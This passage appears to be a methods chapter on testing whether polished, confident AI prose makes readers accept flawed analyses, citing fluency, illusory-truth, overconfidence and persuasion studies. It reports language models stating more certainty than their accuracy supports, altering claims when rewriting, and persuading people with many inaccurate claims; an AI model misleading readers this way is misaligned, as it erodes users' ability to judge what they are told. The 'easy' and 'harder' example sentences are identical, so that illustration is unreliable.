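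A *manipulation check* tests whether readers notice the intended difference. The researcher asks a separate group how professional, confident and easy to read each text seems. For the clinic pair, she wants a clear difference in professionalism and none in confidence. If readers notice no difference in style, a null result in the main experiment is uninformative, because she never really varied the feature. She uses a separate group because asking the main participants about style before they judge the analysis draws their attention to the style, and if she asks afterwards, their judgement of the analysis may influence their answers.

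### What an AI rewrite changes besides style

A language model can produce hundreds of pairs in an hour by rewriting polished versions as plain ones, but it often changes more than the style.

Length is the easiest change to spot. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), rewriting articles in a different style cut their average length from 230.8 to 138.8 words. The paper therefore describes its experiment as a diagnostic test rather than a full causal test of style.

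*Hedges* are harder to control. Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase single sentences that reported scientific findings. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Another AI model judged this, and its judgements matched the human consensus better than the average annotator's did. Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the certainty the same only reduced the average from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so the models no longer leaned towards greater certainty, but many individual paraphrases still didn't match their originals.

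A stray hedge matters because readers use hedges to decide what to believe. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to an AI partner's messages only when they were wrong. People's acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%. If a plain rewrite of the clinic analysis included the claim that reminders "might" save 1,000 appointments, the extra hedge could produce a difference that the researcher would wrongly attribute to style.

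Claims can change as well. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models edit student essays on self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready. A model told to correct only the grammar reversed the student's reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion and dropped the "perhaps".

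Automatic similarity scores are a weak safeguard against such changes. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 research papers to sound more or less confident, under detailed rules for preserving the content. The less confident versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, yet their similarity to the originals was 0.998 out of 1. A score that barely changes with twelve extra hedges per 1,000 words could easily miss a reversed comparison. A measure of factual consistency was more sensitive, at 0.895, and rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed the hedging and emphatic words. The more confident versions had only 0.7 fewer hedges per 1,000 words than the originals, so the experiment mainly compares heavy hedging with ordinary academic prose.

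There are several remedies, and they address different parts of the problem.

**Human editing** gives the most control. Park and colleagues changed tone by substituting words such as "might" or "definitely", and average length differed by only 1.5 tokens (words or parts of words). Abdulhai and colleagues found that students changed the meaning of their essays less than models did when revising them. However, they also measured this with a similarity score, and the students were trying to improve their arguments rather than preserve them. Human editors also make mistakes, and they work slowly, which limits how many texts a study can include.

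**Claim-by-claim comparison** reveals changes in content, no matter who made them. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) used human reviewers to check that the content was unchanged in a random sample of 320 pairs of research ideas and their restyled versions. A sample can be used to estimate how common changes are, but any changes in the unchecked pairs remain. With 40 texts, it is feasible to check every claim in every pair.

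Using several rewrites of each text reduces the effect of accidental changes in any one of them. If three editors each write a plain version of the clinic analysis, one editor's unlucky phrase affects only a third of the people who read a plain version. But averaging across rewrites cannot remove a change they all share, such as the models' tendency to state claims with more certainty.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting a text twice and comparing the two rewrites, so that changes common to both cancel out. They tested this on reward models, which score a language model's answers. A film review full of typos scored −7.6. When a model rewrote it so that it no longer started with a vowel, the model also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two scores would wrongly suggest that the first letter matters. When the model rewrote the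 review again to restore the vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so the first letter had made no difference. For the clinic analysis, a researcher would have a model make the text plain, then have it polish the plain version, and compare those two outputs. The method assumes that side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the effect of the feature. That is doubtful here, because a model may add certainty when it polishes and remove it when it simplifies.

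**A factorial design** deliberately varies the side effect. The researcher writes the clinic analysis in four versions: polished with hedges, polished without, plain with hedges and plain without. Comparing the two polished versions with the two plain ones shows the effect of polish, because hedging is balanced between the pairs. The same readers' responses can be used to estimate the effect of hedging. The design can also show whether one feature changes the effect of the other, though this takes many more readers. It works only for side effects that the researcher has thought of, so the claims still need to be checked.

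### Assigning the versions and registering the analysis

Each reader should see only one version of a text, since a person who spots the mistake in one version will recognise it in the other. *Grounded but Misleading* (2026), a study of AI explanations of possible scam messages, had each participant judge nine items and showed them only one version of each. A rotation called a Latin square balanced the versions across items and participants. In the clinic experiment, half the readers would get the polished analysis and the other half the plain one.

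Before collecting data, the researcher publishes a date-stamped plan, which is called *preregistration*. It states the main comparison, the number of readers, the statistical model and the rules for excluding anyone. Without it, she has too many chances to find an effect that isn't there. Three kinds of error and four outcomes, such as acceptance, confidence, trust and reading time, give 12 comparisons. If polish had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still reach the 5% significance level 46% of the time.

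Exclusion rules need the same care. Park and colleagues dropped responses that took less than 60 seconds. If people read one version faster, such a rule removes more of that version's readers and undoes the random assignment. It is safer to exclude people based on something that happens before they see the text, such as failing an attention check.

The plan should also report acceptance of correct and wrong analyses separately for each version, so that others can calculate sensitivity and criterion. Park and colleagues found people reported errors in 40.5% of explanations with a confident tone and 47.0% with the original wording. These figures appear to include error-free explanations, because the average for flawed explanations alone was about 58%. When the tone was confident, readers may have missed more errors, raised fewer false alarms, or both.

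### Who judges, and under what conditions

*Evaluators.* Style can make a visible difference only when the error is neither too hard nor too easy for the evaluators to catch. People who can't work with percentages will accept both versions of the clinic analysis, and people who check such figures for a living will probably reject both. Researchers therefore pilot their texts to find errors that some readers catch and others miss. The result then applies to readers of similar ability and errors of similar difficulty. To test whether polished prose misleads clinic managers, researchers should recruit clinic managers or people with similar knowledge.

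*Time limits.* *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, removed the evidence and explanations when the time for a claim ran out, and participants then had to decide. A limit gives everyone the same time to check and resembles hurried work, but more people will decide without checking anything. It can also change the effect of style, since readers who finish an easy text sooner have more time left to check the numbers. Results under a tight limit are weak evidence of how people judge a text when they have hours to check it.

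Crowd workers paid a flat fee earn more per hour by skimming. A bonus for each correct judgement, such as the 25 cents that Palod and colleagues paid, gives them a reason to read carefully. If polish still leads them to accept more wrong analyses when they are paid for correct judgements, indifference is a less likely explanation. The bonus should be the same for accepting a correct analysis as for rejecting a wrong one, because paying only for errors found encourages people to reject everything.

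*The share of wrong analyses.* Readers who notice that half the analyses are wrong may become suspicious. A researcher who wants to apply the result to a mostly reliable system can randomly assign some readers a set with few wrong analyses and check whether polish has the same effect. She will need many more readers for that group.

Measuring an effect in readers who have been warned about errors doesn't show how large it would be in unsuspecting readers. The question itself can be a warning, as when Park and colleagues asked, "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" Participants in *Show me the evidence* instead chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, which is closer to a decision at work. Even a neutral question arouses suspicion after several analyses. Researchers can avoid this by giving each person a single analysis, as Park and colleagues did,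 but they then need far more people.

### How many readers, and how many texts

Suppose the researcher expects polish to raise false acceptance from 45% to 55%. She wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, at the 5% significance level. If every judgement is independent, the number of judgements of wrong analyses she needs for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ (0.55 − 0.45)² ≈ 390

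The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The required number of judgements is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the rise to be detected, so detecting a rise of 5 points instead of 10 takes about four times as many.

Judgements by the same person are rarely independent, because some people accept nearly everything. If each reader judges m wrong analyses and the correlation between two judgements by one reader is r, the researcher must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With eight wrong analyses per reader and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, so she needs about 660 judgements per version. That is about seven times as many as Palod and colleagues had for each type of explanation. She needs 83 readers per version, or 166 in total. Readers must also judge correct analyses, which don't count towards the 660.

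This calculation assumes that each reader sees only one style. If each reader instead judges four polished and four plain texts, a generally lenient reader is lenient towards both, and much of the difference between readers cancels. The researcher then needs about 88 readers in total, if polish affects everyone equally. But readers who see both styles may notice the contrast and guess what the study is about.

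Neither figure allows for differences between texts. Polish might hide an arithmetic mistake well but barely hide a missing cost. Suppose its effect averages 10 points but varies between texts with a standard deviation of 10 points. With only eight wrong texts, this variation gives the average a standard error of 10 ÷ √8, or about 3.5 points. The limited number of judgements adds a standard error of about 3.6 points, for a combined standard error of about 5 points. Power falls from 80% to about 50%. More readers would reduce only the error from the limited number of judgements. With 40 wrong texts, the standard error from variation between texts falls to 1.6 points and power recovers to about 73%, so she would still need somewhat more readers to reach 80%. Each person can still judge only eight of the 40, which gives about 17 judgements of each text in each version.

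*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* points out that standard power calculations ignore this variation and so give the wrong answer when samples of people respond to samples of texts or images. The analysis also needs a statistical model in which both readers and texts vary. A model in which only readers vary can support a conclusion about the eight texts in the study, but not about AI-written analyses in general. For the same reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should use new texts as well as new people, and often more texts than the original.

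How the researcher chooses the 40 also matters. Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, explain that carefully edited pairs isolate the feature but may not resemble the texts people encounter. A random sample of real texts is realistic, but other features vary along with the one of interest. In their example, social media posts with profanity may also cover different topics from posts without it. They propose sampling many texts from a model or database, with probabilities that make the two groups similar in their other measured features. Unmeasured differences can still affect the result. Edited pairs are the better choice for a first test of a suspected route. A sample of unedited AI analyses can then show whether the effect persists in ordinary use.

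### Why a questionnaire cannot show the path

If polish does raise false acceptance, the reason may be that polished prose makes the writer seem expert and that readers check experts less. To test this, the researcher asks readers to rate the writer's expertise from 1 to 7. Perceived expertise is the proposed *mediator*, the step through which polish has its effect.

A standard mediation analysis multiplies two numbers. Suppose polish raises rated expertise by 1 point on average and, among readers of the same version, acceptance is 4 percentage points higher for each extra point. The analysis then attributes 1 × 4 = 4 of the 10 percentage points to perceived expertise.

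The 1-point rise is a causal effect because the researcher randomised the style, but the 4-point difference is only a correlation because she did not randomise the ratings. Readers who are unsure about percentages may both accept the clinic analysis and think its writer an expert, even if neither reaction influences the other. Readers may also rate the writer as an expert because they have already accepted the conclusion. To avoid this, the researcher could ask for the rating before the judgement, but that invites readers to think about the writer's competence, which may change how they judge.

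Park and colleagues' data have the same limitation. Among people who saw flawed explanations, those who reported an error rated their trust in the system at 1.99 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.12 for those who didn't. The researchers note that they measured whether people found the error but did not assign people to find or miss it. Finding a mistake may lower trust, but distrustful people may also look harder for mistakes or report them more readily.

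A better test changes the mediator directly. The researcher could give half the readers of each version reliable information about the writer's competence, such as how many of the writer's previous analyses were correct. If polish works by suggesting expertise, polish should matter less to readers who already have better evidence of expertise. The record could also make readers more careful in general, so she would use the record of a moderately reliable writer and check whether acceptance of correct analyses also changes.

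## Fluent prose and a finished look

Polished prose might make readers more likely to accept false claims even if they never think about the writer's expertise, because sentences that are easy to read may feel true. Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information *processing fluency*. *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences* (2002) distinguishes *perceptual fluency*, the ease of making out what is on the page, from *conceptual fluency*, the ease of working out what it means. Clear type mainly helps with the first and a well-ordered sentence with the second. A finished look is different from fluent prose, since a document can have neat headings and tables and still be hard to follow.

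### How ease can pass for truth

A reader reaches the clinic analysis's false claim that reminders "would therefore save about 1,000 appointments a year" and understands it without effort. It may be easy to understand because it fits what she already knows, which would be some reason to believe it, or because the sentence is short and the type is clear, which has nothing to do with whether it is true. She can't tell which caused the ease, and if she attributes it to the claim itself, she becomes more inclined to accept the claim.

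Judging a claim's truth by how easy it is to process is often sensible. A peer reviewer of *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) points out that fluency goes along with things people reasonably use to judge truth, such as whether a claim is coherent and whether other people believe it. People go wrong because they are insensitive to the source of the ease. The same reviewer notes that ease loses its influence once people attribute it to something irrelevant. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) list several irrelevant sources in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, including the font, the contrast between text and background, and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. A language model's smooth sentences could be another, and readers are probably less likely to notice them than an odd font.

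### Colour, repetition and truth

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested whether people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easier to read. The study showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often.

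The effect was small, with a Cohen's *d* of about 0.13 (the difference between two averages in standard deviations, not the d′ that measures sensitivity). To detect a difference that small between two separate groups with 80% power, a researcher would need about 930 people in each group (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.13²).

The effect of colour contrast on truth judgments may also be unreliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) varied colour contrast in two online studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. Sudden switches from low to high contrast made no difference either, although a 2008 experiment had found that they did. After combining their results with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

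Repetition has a larger and better established effect. In a typical experiment, people read a set of statements and later judge the truth of a mixture of old and new ones. They tend to rate the old ones as truer, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues pooled 70 studies and estimated the effect at *d* = 0.49. The manuscript of the 2026 meta-analysis covered 108 studies, but its statistical reviewer warned that its estimate was probably too high because the analysis showed signs of publication bias that the researchers had not corrected for.

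The usual explanation of repetition's effect is that people process a statement more easily the second time. But repetition also makes a statement familiar, and someone who remembers hearing it before may take that as corroboration. So the larger effect of repetition doesn't show how much ease of processing alone affects belief. It also doesn't show that conceptual fluency matters more than perceptual fluency, because the experiments did not make repetition and colour contrast equally strong.

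An AI-written analysis often states its conclusion in the summary, the body and the recommendation. This repetition might make readers more likely to believe the conclusion, through the illusory truth effect. But the standard experiments on that effect use separate trivia statements, so whether it occurs within a single document still needs testing.

### Readers who know better

Most of these experiments used statements that people could not confirm or reject from memory. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) included statements on subjects their participants knew about, and found that repetition made these seem truer as well. Many psychologists had assumed that knowledge would protect people, so that hearing "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" twice would not fool anyone who knew that the Pacific is larger.

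Fazio and colleagues then compared two models of what happens in the reader's mind. In the first, a reader who finds a statement easy may answer "true" without consulting her memory. In the second, she searches her memory first and relies on ease only if she finds nothing. Let K be the chance that she retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that she goes by ease, and G the chance that she guesses "true" when she has neither. The probability that she calls a false statement true is then:

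- ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G
- knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Suppose a reader has a 90% chance of knowing that a statement is false (K), and a 50% chance of guessing that it is true when neither knowledge nor ease of reading decides the answer (G). Repetition raises the chance that the reader accepts the statement because it is easy to read (F) from 10% to 20%. If the reader responds to ease before consulting knowledge, the overall chance of accepting the statement rises from 14.5% to 24%. If the reader consults knowledge first, it rises only from 5.5% to 6%.

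The data from 2015 favoured the first model, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes the comparison. In the original knowledge-first model, different combinations of parameter values gave identical predictions, so the data could not determine the values. The model also assumed that people reject a known falsehood as easily as they confirm a truth. With both problems fixed, neither model clearly fitted the earlier data better. Two new experiments with 324 people included obviously false statements to distinguish the models, and the results supported the knowledge-first model. Age may also matter, as Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017) report in *Competing cues* that older adults rely on what they know even when a false statement feels easy to process.

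In the models' terms, the manager who read the fraud-screening analysis failed to retrieve the relevant knowledge, so how easily the text read could have influenced her even if people normally consult their knowledge first. The dispute matters more for plain factual errors, such as a wrong population figure for the reader's own city.

### Long words and awkward type

Prose can sound impressive and still be hard to read. In some of the experiments the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2006, he replaced ordinary words with needlessly long synonyms, and readers thought less of the writer. If a model pads an analysis with grand vocabulary, readers may therefore think less of the analysis because it is harder to read.

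Even if easy reading makes people think less carefully, making text harder to read does not seem to improve their reasoning. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported in 2007 that people did better on problems with tempting wrong answers when the type was hard to read. In one such problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Later researchers could not reproduce the benefit. In 2015, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled 17 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found that hard-to-read type did not improve scores.

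This failure doesn't rule out that ease of reading affects belief, since a reader might take ease as a sign of truth without changing how hard she thinks. But it removes one reason to expect such an effect, and it gives little support for making AI output harder to read in the hope that people will check it.

### Finished documents in real conversations

A finished look may make a claim more believable even when the wording stays the same. *The photo-truthiness effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) describes experiments in which people were more likely to judge a claim true when it came with a related photo that gave no evidence for it. One hypothesis is that the photo makes the claim easier to process by bringing related ideas to mind. Headings and tables might have a similar effect, although a heading may not supply new ideas the way a photo does.

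The largest dataset on AI output comes from the *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026), in which "fluency" means users' skill in working with AI. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used a Claude model to classify 9,830 conversations from a single week, recording whether the user did each of 11 things, such as stating a goal or checking a fact. In the 1,209 conversations where Claude produced an *artifact*, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool, users were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points).

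These users were more involved in other ways. They were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 points), specify a format (14.5 points), and refine the work over several exchanges (9.7 points). Across the whole sample, conversations with such refinement were 5.6 times as likely to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning. Differences in refinement therefore can't explain the drop in questioning, because more refinement would, on its own, predict more questioning.

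Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as finished, but it also gives two other explanations. People may ask for artifacts when precision matters less, such as for a screen layout rather than a legal analysis. Or they may check artifacts outside the conversation, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Either could produce the drop even if polish had no effect. Anthropic compared conversations with and without artifacts rather than polished and rough output, and it describes the results as correlational.

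Like the transcripts that Biswas and Lin classified, these conversations don't show how often users accepted a wrong answer. To find out whether the finished look matters, Anthropic could randomly assign users to see the same output either as an artifact or as ordinary text in the chat.

### Three evaluators and four chatbots

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) examined how people judge chatbot answers. Three evaluators assessed answers from four chatbots in three rounds of 10, 7 and 6 prompts. They used five-point scales in the first two rounds and reported errors directly in the third. Two analysts judged the answers themselves before reading the evaluators' comments.

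Several prompts in the third round were about things that do not exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. The researchers considered the list speculative and misleading because there was no charter to change, but none of the evaluators reported a problem.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that people recognise fewer errors as answers become more fluent. They never varied fluency, so they cannot rule out that the evaluators would have missed the same errors in clumsy prose. All the evaluators and analysts belonged to the research team, and they described their workload as overwhelming. The researchers report that evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, but the prompts and scoring forms also changed between rounds, so the cause is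 unclear.

The study is more useful as a warning about questionnaires. Evaluators often mixed up the criteria, for example by marking an answer down for correctness when they wanted more depth. Their scores seemed to follow their general impression of the text, so ratings of "accuracy" may partly measure how much they liked it.

### Provenance density

If readers can't rely on good prose, an interface could show them the evidence instead. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, propose a score called *provenance density*, which appears beside a text and indicates how well outside sources support it. Software splits the text into claims and searches the web for each one. It then calculates:

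D = (1 − P) × tanh[ ⅕ × Σ (total source weight for each claim)^1.2 ]

The sum runs over all the claims. A source's weight is its reputation multiplied by the cube of how closely its text matches the claim. Reputation ranges from 0.1 for sites such as Reddit to 1 for sites such as Wikipedia. The function tanh keeps the score below 1. To find P, the software generates five answers to the same question and calculates the share of pairs in which the answers contradict each other.

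The formula can miss a single error in a good analysis because it adds up support across claims but never divides by the number of claims. A text with five claims, each perfectly matched by three sources of the highest reputation, scores 0.999 when P is 0. If its writer adds five fabricated claims with no sources, and P stays at 0, it still scores 0.999. The matching also uses only capitalised words, so a claim with the right names and a wrong number can match perfectly. The software looks up claims one at a time, so it wouldn't detect that the clinic analysis had taken a quarter of the wrong total.

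Zhang and colleagues tested the software on 200 answers from a language model, 41 of which another model judged to be wrong. The score barely separated wrong answers from right ones. If someone picked one of each at random, the wrong answer would have the lower score 53.5% of the time, where 50% is chance. The contradiction check alone did better, at 60%. The web evidence alone did slightly worse than chance, at 47%, possibly because many sources repeat popular misconceptions.

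In a separate experiment, 81 people without expert knowledge of the topics each rated three short summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The researchers had matched the fabricated summaries to the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style. The average ratings were:

| What appeared with the summary | Fabricated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| A "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 |
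| The provenance display | 3.93 | 8.08 |

Instead of using the software's scores, the researchers set the display to show strong support for every true summary and none for any fabricated one. Participants only had to believe the display to tell them apart, so the experiment shows that people will use a reliable indicator when they have one. Zhang and colleagues call the result an upper bound and say the next step is to study displays that are sometimes wrong.

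They also regard the first row as confirming a "fluency trap", in which readers trust well-written falsehoods. But every summary was well written, so the study couldn't compare fluent text with clumsy text. Readers also can't tell from memory that an unfamiliar molecule is invented, even if the summary is badly written. The topics differed too, since among the summaries without a display, the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha and the true one was about quantum computing. One participant reported judging accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed", which suggests that some readers use fluency as a cue but doesn't show how often it misleads them.

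### An experiment that separates sentences from layout

Park and colleagues varied the tone of AI explanations, but a confident sentence can be easy or hard to read. To test ease itself, a researcher needs matched pairs that differ only in sentence structure. Here is an easy version of the error in the clinic analysis:

> The clinic schedules 4,000 appointments a year. Reminders cut missed appointments by a quarter, so they would save about 1,000 a year.

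And a harder one:

> The clinic schedules 4,000 appointments a year. Reminders cut missed appointments by a quarter, so they would save about 1,000 a year.

She then presents each version in two layouts. One looks like a finished report, with formatted headings, generous spacing and a clean font. The other shows the same words, including the headings, as unformatted text. The finished version should have no logo or named author, which might suggest expertise, and no new table, which might put the mismatched numbers side by side. Lines should break in the same places in both layouts. Zhang and colleagues did this by fixing the width of the text column and leaving blank space where the display would have appeared.

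This gives four versions of every analysis, some correct and some with a planted error. The researcher assigns each reader one version throughout and compares acceptance of correct and wrong analyses. Easy sentences could affect readers in different ways:

| What easy sentences do | Correct analyses accepted | Wrong analyses accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make claims feel true | More | More | Unchanged |
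| Make readers check less | Unchanged or more | Many more | Lower |
| Leave more effort for checking | Unchanged or more | Fewer | Higher |

Clear prose can hide a mistake, but it can also help readers find one, because a reader who has to untangle a sentence may never get as far as checking the arithmetic. These effects could cancel out, so researchers should measure reading times and ask readers to mark the error.

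Contrast between texts may also matter. The repetition effect is larger when people judge a mixture of repeated and new statements than when they judge only repeated ones. If ease of reading works the same way, an experiment that mixes easy and hard analyses will overestimate the effect on someone who reads only a chatbot's uniformly smooth prose. The researcher could give another group a mixture and check whether the effect is larger.

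Before starting, she should decide the smallest effect that would matter to her. Suppose she chooses a 5-percentage-point rise in false acceptance. If readers accept about half the wrong analyses and easy sentences have no effect, she needs about 1,570 independent judgements per sentence style for an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval will exclude a 5-point rise. If each reader judges eight wrong analyses, and judgements are as correlated as in the earlier calculation, she needs about 2,670 judgements per style, or 670 readers in all. She can use the same readers to compare layouts. If results also vary between texts, she would need still more readers.

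If readers found the easy versions easier and read them faster, but the interval excluded a 5-point rise in false acceptance, the result would count against sentence-level fluency as a cause. Lower false acceptance with easy sentences would be stronger evidence against it. If only the finished layout raised false acceptance, a developer would have reason to change how documents look, but little reason to make the sentences harder.

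## Signs of expertise: confidence, technical vocabulary, length and citations

A reader may also accept the clinic analysis because the writer seems to know about clinics. The conclusion is worded firmly, and a model could easily add technical terms, another page of detail and a list of sources. Readers who cannot check an argument must rely partly on such signs, and this often works when the writer is human.

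A sign of expertise is useful to the extent that it appears more often in correct analyses than in wrong ones. Suppose human consultants sound confident in 80% of their correct analyses and 40% of their wrong ones. A confident tone then doubles the odds that an analysis is correct, so a reader who thought it 50% likely to be correct should now think it 67% likely. If a language model sounds confident in 95% of both, its tone carries no information about whether an analysis is correct. A reader who still moves to 67% will accept more correct analyses and more wrong ones without getting better at telling them apart, so her criterion falls and her sensitivity stays the same.

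### Confidence

The *confidence heuristic* is treating a speaker's confidence as a sign that she is right. It is reasonable because people usually feel surer of things they know, and because someone who is often confidently wrong loses her listeners. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people who answered yes-or-no questions estimated their accuracy at 70% on average, only about 4 points too high. They gave nearly 35% of their answers only a 50% chance of being right. Every model's stated confidence was higher than the people's. When people were completely sure, they were about as overconfident as the models, but they were less overconfident when they were less sure.

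A model's prose can also hide useful information about its accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o answer exam or trivia questions, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer. In randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the model assigned the correct one a higher probability 75–78% of the time. When 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and rated how likely each answer was to be correct, they rated the correct answer in such pairs higher only 59–60% of the time, where 50% is chance.

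The probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues recorded separated true continuations of a text from false ones, though imperfectly. This counts against *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025), which argues that nothing inside a model separates the two, and that "forced confidence" takes the place of human self-monitoring. Much of the information in those probabilities is lost when the model writes its explanation. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it goes on to produce words that fit it. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) offers some support for this, since models were less overconfident when they estimated their confidence without producing an answer.

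People in the first experiment also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on exam questions, but this partly reflects the choice of questions. The researchers chose them to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50–55% of them correctly. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers told the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their real confidence. Each step down in wording clearly lowered people's estimates. This agrees with Park and colleagues, whose readers reported fewer errors when the tone was confident. But the instruction could change the argument as well as the tone. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure,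 it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Readers may have doubted the answer because of this bad argument. The shortest versions avoided the problem because they contained only the answer and the phrase about certainty.

Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's real confidence. In these, people told correct answers from wrong ones better than people had with the ordinary explanations. So the confidence heuristic can help readers if a model's wording tracks its accuracy. However, this result comes from selecting existing judgements, and nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know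 the right one.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on strongly worded answers 55–79% of the time, depending on the language. The paper multiplies this share by the model's rate of overconfidence to estimate an "overreliance risk" of 7–12% for GPT-4o. This assumes that people rely on confident wrong answers as often as on confident correct ones. That is roughly true of readers who know nothing about the subject, but the estimate overstates the risk for anyone who can catch some of the errors.

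Models can also remove the doubts a human writer expressed. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI models passed texts about artificial sweeteners from one to the next about 100 times. Hedged wording became more assertive, and readers found the result more credible. A text that was assertive from the start also gained credibility, so added certainty cannot be the whole explanation. Readers' intentions to act on the texts did not rise to match.

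### Length

Someone who knows little about appointment systems soon runs out of things to write, so a long, detailed analysis from a person shows at least some knowledge or effort. But a model can add 100 words with very little computation.

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of explanations in the same experiment. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The remaining responses gave only the answer and the phrase about certainty, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But the longer explanations did not make people better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one had the higher rating 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with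 none. On the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference between them.

Longer explanations therefore seem to have made people more willing to believe an answer without making them better at judging it. Steyvers and colleagues infer that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. But the longer texts also gave more reasons, and a reader may sensibly prefer an answer with reasons to one without. Most participants could not evaluate the reasons. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Testing the effect of length alone would require adding true sentences that give no further support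 for the conclusion.

### The number of claims

Longer texts usually contain more facts, and a person who can produce many relevant facts has probably studied the subject. A model can instantly produce many statements that look like relevant facts, whether or not they are true.

The largest study, which Maynard cites, is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), with nearly 77,000 participants. Models argued for positions on 707 political issues, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

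The extra claims were less accurate. When instructed to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. A person talking to the fact-supplying version therefore saw nine or more inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two.

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the inaccurate claims were a by-product of making many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Their other evidence is correlational. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

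*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people who competed for cash prizes. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the policy issues and prepared for about eight hours. The models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Compared with a neutral conversation, the models also increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

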